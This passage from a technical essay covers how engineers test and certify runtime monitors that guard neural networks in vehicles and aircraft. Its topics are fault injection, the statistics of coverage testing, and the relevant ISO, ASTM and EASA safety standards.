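Yang and Wang's way of counting failures also favours the monitor, because they logged a failure when the network broke their rule for detecting nearby pedestrians and built the monitor to check the same rule. A list that put a pedestrian in the wrong place would have satisfied the rule, so it would not have been among the 31 failures. The two mislabelled pedestrians that the monitor missed suggest the kind of error that the rule does not cover. Yang and Wang acknowledge that the monitor is only as good as its specification. They also describe adjusting thresholds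 on both ordinary and difficult scenarios, and the results count as an independent test only if the test used different scenarios.

Larger trials quickly become impractical. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 99% of errors, engineers must test it on 299 errors with no misses. Collecting that many errors would take fewer than 1,000 simulated drives at the rate in the difficult runs. If the network makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours on the road, it would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous driving by one car. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000, provided each kind of input is as common in testing as in service.

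Representative test data are hard to obtain for a monitor meant to catch the unexpected. Engineers can hold back some known anomalies and measure how many the monitor flags. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that the result is valid only if those anomalies are representative of future ones, which nobody can test before deployment. It makes the same point about monitors that check the operational design domain, but for those it recommends that independent teams collect the test data as a partial remedy.

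### Injecting faults

Engineers use fault injection to cause errors that are too rare to wait for. They disturb a component many times and sort the results into three groups: the disturbance had no effect, the component fell silent, or it delivered a wrong output. Only a wrong output violates fail-silence.

The method comes from conventional computers. *Experimental evaluation of the fail-silent behavior in computers without error masking* tests whether simple checks on a single computer's behaviour can stop it quickly enough to make it nearly fail-silent, without a second computer for comparison. The researchers injected about 20,000 different faults through the pins of the chips in two systems. Rela, Madeira and Silva (1996), in *Experimental evaluation of the fail-silent behaviour in programs with consistency checks*, report that in earlier experiments of this kind, more than 10% of faults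 could cause a violation of fail-silence. Those computers relied on checks such as memory protection, which stops a program that tries to access memory not assigned to it. A program that runs normally but adds two numbers wrongly passes these checks, just as a neural network can overlook a pedestrian without the software crashing or reporting an error.

The violation rate depends on which faults engineers count. Suppose they inject 10,000 faults, of which 6,000 have no effect, 3,900 make the component go silent and 100 produce wrong outputs. The violation rate is 1% of all faults but 2.5% of those that had an effect, and the second figure is the fairer measure of the checks. With enough injections, engineers can estimate the rate much more precisely than in a driving trial. If 20,000 faults caused no violations, the upper limit on the rate would be 0.015%.

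Recent experiments inject faults into neural networks. *SANAI*, for example, tested its check bits by flipping bits in stored weights. Many of the flips that went undetected did not reduce accuracy, so a missed flip does not necessarily violate fail-silence. To test fail-silence, engineers have to run the network after each flip and examine its output.

Injecting bit flips does not reveal errors that come from training, so engineers test for those by disturbing the input. Yang and Wang recommend cutting out, saturating or biasing the sensor signal, and adding rain, fog, glare or obstructions, while staying within the conditions for which the system was designed. The right answer is easy to determine, because a pedestrian in the clean image is still there after someone adds fog. These tests measure how well the monitor works under such disturbances, but they do not measure its coverage in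 service, which depends on how often each disturbance occurs and on errors in ordinary images that nobody thought to inject.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, gives each safety requirement a level from A to D, with D the strictest. It lets engineers meet a requirement with a separate safety mechanism that detects a failure and brings the car to a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval. Yang and Wang see this as a path to certification for machine learning. They suggest that for a level D function, a network that nobody can fully verify could work alongside a monitor built to a lower level, such as B.

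The standard allows a level D requirement to be split into two independent parts at level B, but then the network has to meet level B as well as the monitor. If the network meets no level, the monitor has to meet level D, as with the gate under IEC 61508. Aviation guidelines take the same approach. Littlewood and Rushby cite a recommendation that a system at aviation's strictest level, A, can consist of a main channel at level C and a monitor at level A.

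Industry engineers interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) said that safety standards mostly do not suit machine learning, so companies often rely on a conventional monitor. One objected that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor", when it should come from both. The same monitor prevented 76% of one version's simulated crashes and 57% of another's, which supports the view that safety depends on both.

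The edition of ISO 26262 in force in December 2026 dates from 2018, and a third is in preparation. ISO (2026) lists 14 October 2026 as the start of voting on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes. Voting at this stage normally takes 12 weeks, so it should end in January 2027. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL expected the new edition to appear in 2027 and to include updates for artificial intelligence. ISO's *WD 26262-7.2*, a draft of Part 7, exempts systems already under development when the edition appears.

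ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a publicly available specification specifically for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO can issue this type of document faster than a full standard. As Yang and Wang summarise it, manufacturers need processes to manage the risks of trained components, including their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and must monitor and improve the components throughout the vehicle's life. Retraining is part of that improvement, so a manufacturer that follows the specification will have to measure its monitor's coverage repeatedly.

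In aviation, ASTM F3269 is the standard closest to the mechanisms described here. Its 2021 edition covers aircraft functions too complex to verify in the usual way, and surrounds them with a monitor, a switch and a simpler recovery function, as in the Simplex architecture. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its guidance on machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. The agency asks developers to monitor in operation whether inputs stay within the design domain and outputs within their performance limits.

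Aviation rules limit how often a dangerous failure may occur, but the guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and prescribe careful development instead. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that current guidance does not explain how to derive a performance requirement for a trained model from a safety limit, and works through an example.

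A neural network checks camera images from a taxiing aircraft for "No Entry" signs. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most one taxi operation in 5,000. Each sign appears in 12 images, and the system raises an alert if the network detects the sign in at least six. If each image is an independent trial, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet this limit. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, at which the system would miss about one sign in 20,000. Checking the network's error rate closely enough takes at least 26,393 independent images.

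The network's misses are unlikely to be independent, because the 12 images show the same sign from the same aircraft within a few seconds. Low sun that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. A network that misses one image in ten is well within reach, and would easily meet the requirement if its misses were independent. But if one sign in 1,000 is invisible in all 12 images, the system will miss signs at five times the permitted rate for that reason alone.
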